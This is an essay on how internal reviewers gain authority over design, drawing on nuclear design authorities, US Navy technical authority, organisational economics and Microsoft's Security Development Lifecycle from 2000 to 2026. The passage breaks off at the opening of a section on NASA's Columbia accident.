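# When internal reviewers gain authority over design: security, aerospace, drug manufacturing, banking and AI safety

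## What separates a reviewer who advises from one who holds design authority?

Many organisations employ people to check what their colleagues make. Software companies have security reviewers, drug manufacturers have quality units, banks have risk managers, and the companies that develop advanced AI systems have safety teams. The general name for such a group is an assurance function. It works inside the organisation and checks the work of the builders, meaning the people and managers responsible for making and delivering the product. (In a bank the builders are traders and lenders, and the product is a trade or a loan.)

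Assurance functions differ in what they can do about a fault they find. Some can only advise, some can stop the product, and a few hold design authority, which is the recognised right to set the requirements a design must meet and to decide on exceptions. A specifier is a reviewer who writes requirements, standards or tools that builders must use, instead of only judging finished work.

Three conditions might plausibly decide whether reviewers gain authority over design. The first is a credible veto. Reviewers have one if they have the right to stop a design, a batch, a trade, a training run or a release, and if builders expect them to use it when warranted and expect top management to uphold it. The second is an external penalty, such as a fine, a lost licence, a lawsuit or the departure of customers. The third is a shared vocabulary, meaning terms, measures and tools that reviewers and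 builders both use to describe a problem.

### A scale of authority

A hypothetical company makes a wall-mounted battery that stores solar power at home and contains several hundred lithium cells. A cell that fails can overheat, and cells too close to it can catch fire as well. The company's five-engineer safety group reviews a new model and concludes that the cells are too close together. What happens next depends on the group's authority.

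| Authority | What reviewers may do | At the battery company |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion that builders may ignore | The group writes a memo recommending wider gaps. The project manager reads it and ships the battery. |
| Right to escalate | Take a disagreement over the project manager's head | The group takes its memo to the chief executive, who has to hear the case and decide. |
| Veto at release | Stop a finished product from shipping | The group refuses to sign. The batteries stay in the warehouse unless the chief executive overrules the refusal. |
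| Ownership of requirements and waivers | Set what every design must achieve and decide who may depart from it | Before anyone draws the next model, the group issues a rule that one burning cell must not ignite another. A team that wants an exception applies to the group. |
| Authorship of tools | Build the software, tests or parts that builders must use | The group maintains the program in which engineers lay out the cells, and the program rejects gaps below the minimum. |

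The biggest change comes when reviewers move from a release veto to owning the requirements. By the time they can veto a battery, the company has spent its money on it and may have promised a delivery date. They write requirements before anyone has drawn the battery, when moving a cell costs almost nothing. This also changes their work, because they need to know what a good battery looks like and describe it in words an engineer can follow, whereas a veto requires them to recognise a bad one.

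A waiver is formal permission to depart from a requirement, and the right to grant one matters about as much as the right to write the requirement. If the project manager can waive the rule on burning cells whenever the schedule is tight, the safety group's rule is only advice. Tools prevent most arguments over waivers, because an engineer who uses the layout program gets the right gap without thinking about it. But if the group has miscalculated the minimum gap, every battery the company makes will have the same flaw.

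Independence is separate from authority. A reviewer is independent if they did not make the thing under review and the people under review do not control their budget, schedule or career. The battery company could give its safety group a veto and still let the project manager set the group's bonuses. It could also hire five experts, put them beyond the project manager's control, and never act on what they write.

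### Where the term comes from

By the 1980s, engineers were using the term "design authority", usually for the company that designed the equipment rather than for a reviewer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Control of Designs and Design Records* (1985), which set out how a military project should arrive at a certified design, described the design authority as "usually but not necessarily the contractor". Under the ministry's later *Configuration Management of Defence Materiel* (2022), the contractor authorises changes during development, and the ministry takes over once it has accepted the equipment for service. An identifiable person or board must have the power to decide on changes throughout the contract.

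Nuclear operators faced a harder version of the problem because a reactor may run for 40 years or longer. Several generations of staff work on it, and some of the firms that designed it will merge or disappear. An advisory group wrote the standard treatment, *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Engineers know it by its series number, INSAG-19. The group feared that an operator would change a procedure or accept a different spare part without understanding the original designers' reasons, and so make an accident more likely.

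As a remedy, the IAEA advisers proposed a formally appointed body inside the operating company, which they named the design authority. It approves every design change and must keep, or have formal access to, the knowledge behind the design, including the calculations, the experimental results and the reasons for each choice. The advisers singled out the power to reject a change as especially important and wanted operators to write it into their formal documents. That power also covers waivers, because a proposal to use a part that misses its specification counts as a design change.

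No operator fully understands all of its steam generators, reactor core and electrical systems. The design authority may therefore assign parts of the plant to "responsible designers", often the original suppliers, who take on a formal duty to maintain their expertise. But the design authority remains responsible for the whole plant. The US Department of Energy applies the same principle to an individual. Its *Design Authority (for Nuclear Facilities Only)* defines the design authority as an engineer who sets the design requirements and may delegate design work but not responsibility for it.

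INSAG-19 gives four reasons for placing this authority with the operator, rather than with the manufacturer as in aviation. Two concern liability. Regulators hold the operator responsible for the design as well as for safe running, and in most countries the law makes the operator alone liable for damage from an accident. The other two are that each plant tends to be a one-off, and that the consortium behind it often forms for that single job. The operator would have to pay for a bad design, and it gained the right to refuse one. This suggests that external penalties matter, although here authority moved between companies rather than between departments. The IAEA has since put the operator's design authority into its safety requirements. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* explains that an operator should have a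 formally designated entity responsible for the safety of the plant's design.

The nuclear design authority comes close to the specifier in the battery company, because it has power over a design that other people mostly drew. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, publishes a guide for its inspectors called *Design Authority Capability* (2025). Under this guide, the design authority should be independent of operations and have a reporting line to the company's board. It should approve or reject design changes and "concessions" (waivers). If a contractor handles minor concessions itself, the design authority should be told about all of them and be able to overturn the contractor's decisions. Sellafield Ltd (2016), which runs a large nuclear site in the north-west of England, has a function of this kind called the "Technical Authority", which reports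 to the managing director by a route that bypasses operations.

If the plant is already running, however, and the design authority thinks the operators are compromising safety, ONR expects it to have formal authority only to recommend a change or a suspension. On the scale above, it owns waivers and can veto a modification, but over daily operation it has something closer to a right to escalate. A single group can therefore occupy several places on the scale, depending on the decision. Inspectors are supposed to check how the design authority and the operators would settle a disagreement. For submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, the design authority is outside the licensed company.

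The US Navy defines technical authority more in terms of rules and tools. In the briefing *NAVSEA Technical Authority and the CAD/PAD Technical Warrant Holder* (2022), John Burchett, a Navy engineer responsible for small explosive devices like those in ejection seats, distinguishes three powers. Programme managers have programmatic authority, which covers cost, schedule and performance. Technical authority is the power to establish, monitor and approve "technical standards, tools, and processes". Certification authority is the power to certify that a product meets those standards, and the technical authority's own documents specify who has it. The Navy can therefore give one person ownership of the requirements and another the power to veto release.

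Congress wrote a version of this into law for ships. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, legislators were responding to a 2018 government audit that concluded the Navy kept overfunding its shipbuilding programmes and getting too little from them. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Senior Technical Authority for each naval vessel class*, a senior official has authority over standards, tools and processes for each class of ship. The official serves a fixed term, long enough for the class to be proven. Only the Secretary of the Navy may remove the official involuntarily, and must give Congress the reasons within 15 days. The Navy may not commit the first construction money for the lead ship of a class until the Secretary has certified, among other things, that the official will approve the ship's specification before the Navy invites bids.

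The law also shows that a reviewer can keep authority while losing some independence. Under the earlier text of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the official had to belong to an organisation outside the chains of command that manage acquisition programmes. Congress amended the section in December 2025, and the official must now belong to an organisation that reports directly to the portfolio acquisition executive. The official still has the power to set standards, but must now also refuse any design requirement that is unnecessary to the ship's approved key performance goals. It is too early to tell whether this will weaken the standards in practice, and the outcome will depend on the people involved.

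### Formal authority and real authority

A reviewer's place on the scale describes a formal right, which can overstate or understate the reviewer's actual influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of why. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The two differ because of information. A boss who can overrule a subordinate will seldom do so if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things.

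In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Both probabilities rise with effort, and effort is costly. If the boss learns the facts, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his own favourite and the boss accepts it, because on average it is worth a fraction *α* of *B* and that beats doing nothing. The boss's expected payoff is then

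*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of her own effort.

The middle term covers the cases where the boss rubber-stamps a proposal. Suppose the safety group is now the boss, with a formal right to decide on the cell layout, and the battery's builders make the proposals. Suppose also that the reviewers have time to understand one design in five, so that *E* is 0.2, and that the builders understand nine in ten. The safety group formally makes every decision, but its own choice prevails in 20% of cases. The builders' choice prevails in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

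Several of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole say shift real authority downwards are common in review work. One is overload, because a boss with too many decisions has no time to learn about each. Burchett, who has formal authority over a whole family of devices and also has a backlog of over-age specifications, ended his briefing by asking for help with what he called "an impossible job without your contributions". Another condition is urgency. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they wait for the finished document before they get involved. A release veto puts the safety group in the same position.

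Reviewers can also have real authority without the formal right to decide. If the chief executive holds that right but knows nothing about lithium cells and trusts the safety group, the group effectively makes the decision. It then has more real authority than an overworked colleague with a veto. Formal rights still matter because they affect what people investigate and what they disclose. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who receives the formal right to decide has more reason to investigate, since nobody else can disregard the findings. They also show that when two parties want very different things, the one without formal authority may withhold information for fear of how the other will use it. If a safety group gains a veto, the builders may therefore send it test data later and in less detail.

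Rubber-stamping makes sense only if the builders' favourite design is, on average, acceptable to the reviewer, and that assumption fits safety review badly. A reviewer who thinks an unexamined battery is more likely to do serious harm than good should refuse it. In practice, though, the pressure to sign remains, because a group that refused everything it had not had time to study would soon lose the chief executive's support.

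Information explains who prevails in a given decision, but not why one group rather than another gets to define the problem. The sociologist Andrew Abbott took up that question in *The System of Professions* (1988), a study of how occupations compete for work. His central idea is jurisdiction, the accepted link between a profession and a set of tasks. Professions claim a task by diagnosing the problem in their own terms, reasoning about it and treating it, and they use a body of abstract knowledge to support the claim. Suppose that a battery catches fire in a customer's garage. The chemists see a problem with the cell materials, the programmers see a fault in the charging software, and the safety group may say that the layout let a small failure spread. The group whose diagnosis the company accepts will probably get the budget and write the next rule.

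Abbott wrote that a profession in such a contest may win full control of a task, divide it with a rival, work as the rival's subordinate, or keep only an advisory right to comment on the rival's work. Advising and holding design authority are thus two possible outcomes of the same contest. Abbott also observed that boundaries which look sharp in law blur in the workplace, where people who work side by side pick up each other's knowledge. This helps explain why a shared vocabulary matters and why it carries some danger for reviewers. Battery engineers who have learned to reason about spreading fires will meet the safety group's criteria more easily, but they may in time decide they can do without the group.

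### A small model of when builders ask for criteria

Some simple arithmetic shows how the three conditions might work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about real companies.

The battery's builders can design as they please and face the safety group at the end, or they can ask at the start what the group will be looking for. Let *f0* be the chance of failing review without the reviewers' criteria and *f1* the chance of failing with them. Let *v* be the chance that management upholds a veto, *D* the cost of the delay that follows, and *K* the cost of designing to the criteria. Builders who do not ask can expect to lose *f0* × *v* × *D*. Builders who ask can expect to lose *f1* × *v* × *D*, and they pay *K* as well. Asking early is therefore worthwhile when

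(*f0* − *f1*) × *v* × *D* > *K*.

Suppose that 40% of designs fail without the criteria and 10% fail with them, that a delay costs $10 million, and that designing to the criteria costs $1 million. Asking early then saves an expected $3 million in delay costs times *v*, the chance that the safety group's objection stands, so builders ask early only if *v* is above one third. If they think management will overrule the group four times in five, *v* is one fifth and they won't ask early. If the group can only advise, *v* is zero and they have no financial reason to ask.

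If management overrules the veto, it avoids the delay but risks a fire and a penalty from outside. If a redesign would remove the danger, management does better to uphold the veto when the chance of harm times the penalty is greater than *D*, the cost of the delay. Suppose the delay costs $10 million and the chance of harm is 10%. With a penalty of $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so management ships the battery. With a penalty of $200 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so management upholds the veto.

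The two calculations connect through *v*. Management upholds a veto only if the chance of harm is above 20% with the $50 million penalty, or above 5% with the $200 million penalty. Suppose a quarter of the designs the safety group rejects carry a risk above 20%, and two thirds carry a risk above 5%. Raising the penalty then moves *v* from 0.25 to about 0.67. That is above one third, so the builders start asking for criteria, even though the safety group's formal powers haven't changed.

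A shared vocabulary changes the other side of the inequality. Suppose the criterion is that the battery must offer "adequate protection against spreading fire". The builders cannot tell what would satisfy the reviewers, so they spend the $1 million and still fail 30% of the time. Now suppose both sides use one test, in which a technician sets fire to a single cell and records whether any neighbouring cell ignites within an hour. The builders can run this test themselves in the first month. Suppose that doing so halves *K* and cuts *f1* to 5%.

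| Case | *f0* | *f1* | *D* | *K* | Builders ask early if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.40 | 0.10 | $10m | $1m | 0.33 |
| Vague criteria | 0.40 | 0.30 | $10m | $1m | 1.00 (impossible) |
| One shared test | 0.40 | 0.05 | $10m | $0.5m | 0.14 |
| Costlier delay | 0.40 | 0.10 | $25m | $1m | 0.13 |

When the criteria are vague, builders have no reason to ask even if management always upholds the veto, but with the shared test they have a reason even if management upholds it only one time in six. A layout program that sets the gap automatically strengthens this effect by bringing *K* close to zero.

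The costlier delay helps reviewers less than the table suggests, because it makes builders more anxious to avoid a veto but also makes management less willing to uphold one. When the delay costs $25 million, even a $200 million penalty with a 10% chance of harm no longer justifies stopping the battery. Reviewers may therefore have the least support from management on the products where builders have the most to lose from a refusal.

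The most serious omission from this arithmetic is the reviewers' skill. The model counts how often a battery fails review, not how often it burns, so it gives full credit to useless criteria that are easy to meet. Reviewers who have never laid out a battery may write such criteria, or ones that no factory can meet. In *Can Systems Engineering Support An Owner-Operator To Be A Design Authority?* (2014), Gallagher, McGrogan and colleagues asked systems engineers how a plant's owner can approve another firm's design when it probably couldn't design a plant itself. They suggested, in part, that the owner examine evidence at planned stages and rely on the designer's own checks where those had proved sound, but they also warned that an owner who takes on the role needs the capability to perform it. ONR expects a design authority to know why the design is as it is and to be able to reproduce the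 calculations if necessary, usually with the original designer's help.

The model also treats the chance of harm as known. In practice, management has to estimate it, often from data that the builders collected, so the argument over the veto becomes an argument over the estimate. The penalty may arrive years later, when the managers who shipped the battery have moved on. The model leaves open who writes the criteria. Builders who want to pass review could hire a consultant or train their own specialist, and somebody with the power to do so still has to recognise the safety group's right to set the criteria. Reviewers who win that right may find it harder to judge a design without preconceptions.

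Finally, the model covers a single battery, while real reviewers and builders deal with each other repeatedly. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior can build a reputation for leaving small matters alone and intervening in important ones. A safety group can build the same reputation by refusing only over important defects. Builders estimate *v* largely from what happened the last time the group said no, so a group that loses a dispute over a trivial defect may have less influence over the next design than one that let the defect pass.

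## How did Microsoft's security reviewers come to set design requirements?

Between 2000 and 2004, Microsoft's security reviewers went from giving advice to writing rules that most of the company's products had to meet. In early 2000 Microsoft set up the Secure Windows Initiative, a team of two or three people assigned to read all the code in Windows and report security flaws for developers to fix. Steve Lipner, who took charge of the team in 2001, later called this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

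The team turned to teaching and consulting instead. Michael Howard, one of its managers, described the work in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (dated 2000, though it covers some events of 2001). In one year the team trained more than 3,000 people. It ran review days, when developers attended a class and then looked for flaws in their own product. It also answered more than 50 emails a day, with questions such as "is this code safe?" Howard doesn't mention any power to delay a product, though the team already had many of the methods that Microsoft later made compulsory, including code scanners and structured meetings that found 20 to 40 threats in two hours.

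### The worms and the halt

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next, infected web servers running Microsoft software. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Lipner managed the response, which he remembered as "pretty awful and chaotic", with "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset". His team had hoped that Windows XP would be better, but Lipner (2010) recounted in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that it too turned out to have a serious flaw, in a feature for finding devices on a network. The external penalty in this case came from customers and the press, and Lipner mentions no fine or lawsuit.

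The remedy came from the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for writing programs. In late 2001 they were about to ship a component on which the security of many other programs would depend, and they stopped all other work until they thought it had few enough flaws. Some of Lipner's staff helped and proposed doing the same for Windows. Glenn Pittaway, later a senior director of software security at the company, told the story in SecurityWeek. Colleagues at first found the idea ridiculous because Windows was a "9,000-person supertanker". Lipner pitched the plan to his director, then to his boss and a vice president, and said of these meetings that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no". By the end of December, senior managers had approved it.

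Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, sent his "Trustworthy Computing" memo to all employees on 15 January 2002. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. Gates wrote that when staff faced a choice between adding features and resolving security problems, "we need to choose security". He also mentioned the .NET review and promised similar ones in the Windows division and elsewhere, so for Windows the memo confirmed a plan already under way. It probably mattered more to the other divisions. Lipner told David Stevenson of CODE Magazine, in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, that the security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened without the Trustworthy Computing Initiative".

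In the last week of January, about four members of Lipner's team trained 8,500 people. On 1 February everyone who worked on Windows stopped their usual work and spent two months looking for security problems. Every file needed an individual developer's sign-off. The effort also changed the design of Windows. Many features no longer ran unless a customer needed them, and others ran with fewer privileges, so that an attacker who broke into one could do less damage. By that summer, most of Microsoft's other large products, including Office, had gone through a similar halt of one to two months. MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reported Lipner's estimate that the Windows effort took 1,400 to 1,500 work years. A financial vice president put the cost at about $100 million, which Lipner thought was probably too low.

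The reviewers weren't ready for this much authority. Lipner said they were "one step ahead of the developers at every turn" and that their methods for analysing threats were "immature and pretty awful". He says one of the team's biggest mistakes was trying to train developers as penetration testers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, because most developers would never be good at it. The shared vocabulary therefore came largely from the halt and did little to help the reviewers win it. The halt did show that management would accept a costly delay for the sake of security. In the model of when builders ask for criteria, expecting management to accept such a delay is what makes it worth asking early.

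In late 2002 and early 2003 the team added a Final Security Review, first used on Windows Server 2003. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that this review significantly changed the product's default configuration. But both the halts and the review came late in development. In 2004 the security team asked senior leaders to make security work compulsory from the start of every project. The meeting ended early. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said, "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". The rules took effect on 1 July.

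Lipner later wrote that winning over the executives had been "surprisingly easy in retrospect". He gave two reasons: everyone understood what could go wrong, and the halts had achieved enough for his team to claim it could do the job. The second reason is not one of the three conditions. A group with a veto, angry customers behind it and a common language could still fail to win authority over design if nobody had seen it improve a product.

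### What the mandatory process required

The rules, called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), applied to software that handled personal data, that organisations would use, or that connected to a network. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Howard said the rules covered about 90% of what Microsoft shipped. A stand-alone game for young children was exempt.

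| Phase | Product team's duties | Central security team's part |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Ask for a security advisor and plan the product's security goals | Assign an advisor, who stays with the project until release and explains the milestones and criteria it must meet |
| Design | Write threat models, record which features are open to attack, add ship criteria if needed | Answer questions and review plans |
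| Implementation | Follow coding standards, run scanning and testing tools, review code | Define the compulsory parts of the process |
| Verification | Review and test the nearly finished product once more | Train and advise |
| Release | Complete a questionnaire and supply evidence | Carry out the Final Security Review |
| After release | Fix the flaws that outsiders report | Trace the cause of each flaw and revise the process |

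A threat model is a document that lists what a component has to protect, how an attacker could get at it, how likely harm is and what will prevent it. It can show that a defence is aimed at the wrong danger. Howard's example was a team that encrypts data on its way to a website when attackers are more likely to break directly into the database. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL. Howard wrote in *How Do They Do It?*, a 2005 magazine article, that a product's design phase was not complete without a threat model. The builders wrote these documents themselves, so they had to reason in the reviewers' terms before most of the code existed.

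Ship criteria are conditions that a product must meet before release. Microsoft set basic criteria for all products, and each product team could add its own. In Lipner and Howard's example, a team working on a new version of a heavily attacked program might agree not to release it until every flaw outsiders reported over a set period was one the team had already found and removed. A team that has agreed to such a condition at the design stage will find it harder to argue in the final week that a particular flaw doesn't matter.

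The rules on code were more specific. The C function strcpy copies text into a reserved area of memory without checking that it fits. If an attacker supplies text that is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring memory and may let the attacker take over the program. Microsoft banned strcpy and similar functions from new code, told teams to remove them from old code over time, and supplied replacements such as strcpy_s, which requires the programmer to state the size of the area. Developers also had to switch on a compiler setting that catches some of these overruns as the program runs, and fix any security problem that two scanning programs flagged.

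Most of these bans were not in the original rules. Lipner described the 2004 version as "pretty rough" and listed banned functions among the later additions. The team learned what to add from flaws found after release. For each one, staff recorded whether the error was in the design or the code, which test or tool could have caught it, and whether the process needed to change. At first they updated the rules every six months.

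By 2012 Microsoft published each set of new security requirements three months before they took effect so that product teams could plan. A product generally had to meet the rules in force on the day it registered for review, but the security engineers could add a requirement at any time if a new threat or a powerful new tool appeared. They owned the requirements in the same sense as the battery company's safety group, although Lipner noted that every update also went through a broad review and a review by senior staff. Each rule was expensive because Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles, and Lipner advised his eventual successor to be rigorous about whether a new requirement would make a difference.

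### Could the reviewers stop a release?

Microsoft's security reviewers could provisionally stop a release. Under *Phase 5*, the release section of the company's 2012 process guide, a product team that missed a requirement had to reach a compromise with its security advisor. If they could not agree, the advisor could not approve the project and, in the guide's words, "the project cannot be released". The team then had to meet the requirement or take the matter to higher management. The team and the advisor wrote a joint report describing the risk and the business reason for accepting it, which normally went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. The guide does not cover what happened if those two executives disagreed.

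This authority falls between a right to escalate and a full veto. Under ordinary escalation, a product ships unless the reviewer interrupts it, whereas at Microsoft the product was held until an executive intervened. The advisor could also grant waivers, which the guide calls exceptions, or refuse them if the risk was too high. A team granted an exception had to fix the problem in the next release. If a team falsely claimed to be exempt or to have passed, it failed immediately and the case went straight to the executives.

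The earlier version of the review was looser. Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that its purpose was to give top management a picture of how well a product would withstand attack. They didn't expect the reviewers to find every remaining flaw. If penetration testing at this stage found many flaws, the product team was supposed to fix them and also return to the phase that had gone wrong, so the review was partly a check on whether the earlier rules had worked.

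Neither author names a release that the review stopped. Perhaps product teams knew the criteria and met them in time, as a credible veto should lead them to do, or perhaps executives usually put the schedule ahead of the reviewers' objections. It is hard to tell without a record of escalations and their outcomes. The best evidence that management would support the reviewers remains the halt of 2002, which caused a far longer delay than any single refusal would have. The review was also only partly independent. A team outside the product group carried it out, but the advisor who signed off the product had guided its security work from the beginning.

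### What the vulnerability counts measure

Lipner and Howard compared security bulletins, the notices Microsoft publishes when it fixes flaws, for products from before and after Microsoft adopted the new methods. They counted only bulletins the company rated critical or important for Windows. Naraine reported their totals for Windows. Howard had published earlier counts, including some for other products, on a Microsoft blog in 2004.

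| Comparison | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 (Lipner and Howard) | First year on sale | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 (Howard's blog) | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | 86% |

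Every count fell sharply, so something probably did improve. But the two Windows counts are hard to reconcile. If both are right and use the same unit, 15 of the 24 bulletins for Windows Server 2003 appeared in the last 45 days of its first year. Either Microsoft suddenly issued many more bulletins or it changed how it counted them. It also rated the severity of the older bulletins retrospectively, since its four-level scale did not exist when Windows 2000 came out. *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) defended this as "an objective analysis". It may have been, but the raters worked for Microsoft, which wanted to show progress.

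Timing is a bigger difficulty. Windows Server 2003 and both service packs came out before the SDL became compulsory in July 2004. All three went through the halt, and Windows Server 2003 also had a Final Security Review, but none followed the full process from the start. Microsoft (2005) dated the first products to do so to November 2005. The counts are therefore evidence about an intensive search for flaws with the chief executive's support, but they provide very little evidence about what happened once reviewers controlled the design requirements.

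Even for the earlier period, nobody can separate the effect of the reviewers' authority from the effects of other changes. Howard's list of causes includes training, better compilers, code scanners, threat models and the removal of unnecessary features. An advisory team could have supplied all of these, but developers might not have used them. Outside conditions changed too. Bulletins record only the flaws people find, so their number depends on how hard people look and which methods they have. Office 2003 met the SDL's standards when it shipped, according to Microsoft's *Securing existing code*, but it still needed many bulletins later because attackers had developed techniques that were only beginning to emerge when it was released.

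A test by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, avoids some of these problems. He fuzzed successive versions of Office, meaning he fed them corrupted files to see whether they failed. Lipner reported in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that Office 2003 had 126 exploitable flaws under this test and Office 2010 had seven. Kaminsky tested both versions the same way, so a change in attackers' interest cannot explain the fall. But Microsoft had itself used fuzzing for years by then, so the test measured the kind of flaw the company had become best at finding. The test also does not show whether voluntary fuzzing would have worked as well.

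### Experts who could only advise

Microsoft's figures lack a comparison group of developers who received the same expertise but no orders. Andreas Poller and colleagues studied something close to this in *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017). They followed one software development group after outside security consultants had tested its product and trained its developers. The developers took the findings seriously and worked on the flaws the consultants had reported, but security did not become part of how the group planned and built its software. The pressure to deliver features continued, managers expected the developers to organise the extra work among themselves, and nobody made security a requirement that had to compete with features for time.

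This resembles the Secure Windows Initiative before 2002, when Microsoft's own experts trained thousands of people but the worms still spread. In both cases, the advisers lacked more than authority. Microsoft had few of them, and Poller's consultants left after a short engagement. A permanent advisory team with a large budget might have done better. A study of one group of developers also can't show how often advice fails, but it does offer a reason for the failure in this case. The developers knew about the problem and agreed that it mattered, but their working routine had no place for it.

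### From banned functions to safe libraries

Programmers who follow a rule against strcpy can still cause an overrun, because they have to give its replacement the size of the memory area and may give the wrong one. Security engineers can go further and build tools that make the error impossible, or nearly so. In *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson illustrated the principle with a circuit that reverses an electric motor. In one design, a switch that sticks halfway short-circuits the battery and may start a fire. If the engineer swaps the positions of the battery and the motor, the same fault short-circuits only the motor.

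Microsoft's .NET was an early example. Its runtime runs .NET programs and checks their use of memory, and Lipner pointed out in 2002 that programmers who used it could not write a buffer overrun.

Christoph Kern's *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014) describes how he and other security engineers at Google applied this idea to websites. Cross-site scripting is a common website flaw. Suppose a visitor posts a comment containing program code. If the site inserts the comment into its page unchanged, the code runs in the browser of everyone who reads it and can act in their name. For years the standard advice to developers was to neutralise such text wherever it appears. A large site has thousands of such places, and missing one leaves the site open to attack.

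Google's engineers moved this task into the libraries that developers use to build pages. These libraries neutralise ordinary text automatically. Functions that can insert active content accept only values of special types, which other parts of the libraries create in ways that the security engineers have checked. If a developer passes ordinary text to one of these functions, the program does not compile. A developer who needs to get round the restriction has to call a clearly marked conversion, and security engineers review those calls.

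The reviewers now read a library and a small number of exceptions instead of the whole website. This is authorship of tools, the highest level on the scale of authority, but the tools still need somebody with the formal power to require the library, convert old code and refuse a conversion that a product team wants. The approach works best for errors that engineers can define exactly. A compiler can check whether text has been through the right function, but not whether a company has kept a secret key for too long.

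### Did the authority last?

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people in 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a secret key from 2016 that Microsoft used to sign proofs of identity. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts as well. The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, through an alert it had built itself.

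The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The Board found "a corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". One reason it gave was that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It advised Microsoft's leaders to consider postponing new features until security had substantially improved. Gates had similarly promised 22 years earlier to put security before features.

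In the year of the intrusion, Microsoft added six requirements to the SDL, retired six and made major changes to 19 more (Microsoft, 2024). It still requires all its development teams to follow the SDL. The reviewers had kept their formal authority over development while the company as a whole, in the Board's view, neglected security.

One likely explanation is that the SDL was developed for products that a team finishes and ships, while several of the failures in 2023 concerned how Microsoft ran its own systems. Staff left an old key in use, and in 2021 they let a laptop from a newly acquired company join the corporate network without noticing that an attacker had compromised it. This explains only part of the case. The flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts was in the design of an authentication system, and a threat model is supposed to catch that kind of flaw. Microsoft had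 also adapted the SDL to cloud services by 2010. The written rules may have stayed the same while managers became less willing to spend money on the work those rules required.

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had committed the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. This is about 31,000 work years, or roughly 20 times Lipner's estimate for the Windows halt. Microsoft called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. In Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentator rejected an earlier version of this claim because Microsoft, unlike in 2002, had not stopped developing its main products. The objection has some force on the question of authority, because a company can hire many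 people to work on security without ever delaying a product for them.

The programme puts more pressure on individual managers than the SDL did. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that one third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reported that every employee also has a security goal that counts in performance reviews. The bonus rule gives executives a personal reason to uphold a reviewer's refusal, but its effect depends on who judges their performance and whether the other two thirds reward shipping quickly.

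*Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's progress report for July, described a network of deputy chief information security officers, who are accountable for security, and a central register of risks. It also reported that default settings stopped 83% of the company's pipelines, the automated systems that assemble software, from downloading components from unapproved sources. Like a safe library, these settings protect engineers' work without the engineers having to remember them. A summary page, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), listed three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. These are the company's own measures, and most of them record how widely a control applies. They provide less information about how often attackers still get in, or about what happens when a security officer and a product manager disagree.

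The 2026 report also described a new system of several AI agents that Microsoft had built to examine a cloud service's source code, settings, network and running state together. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. In 2000, the company had asked two or three people to read all of the Windows code. A security team with such a system can learn far more about a design before it has to decide. This eases the overload that Aghion and Tirole described, but the team still needs the right to make builders fix the problems it finds.

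## What happened to engineering authority at NASA and at Boeing?

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. NASA employed safety staff to catch such dangers. Some of them sat on the teams that discussed the foam while Columbia was in orbit, but they were "largely silent", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

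### Why the safety staff were silent

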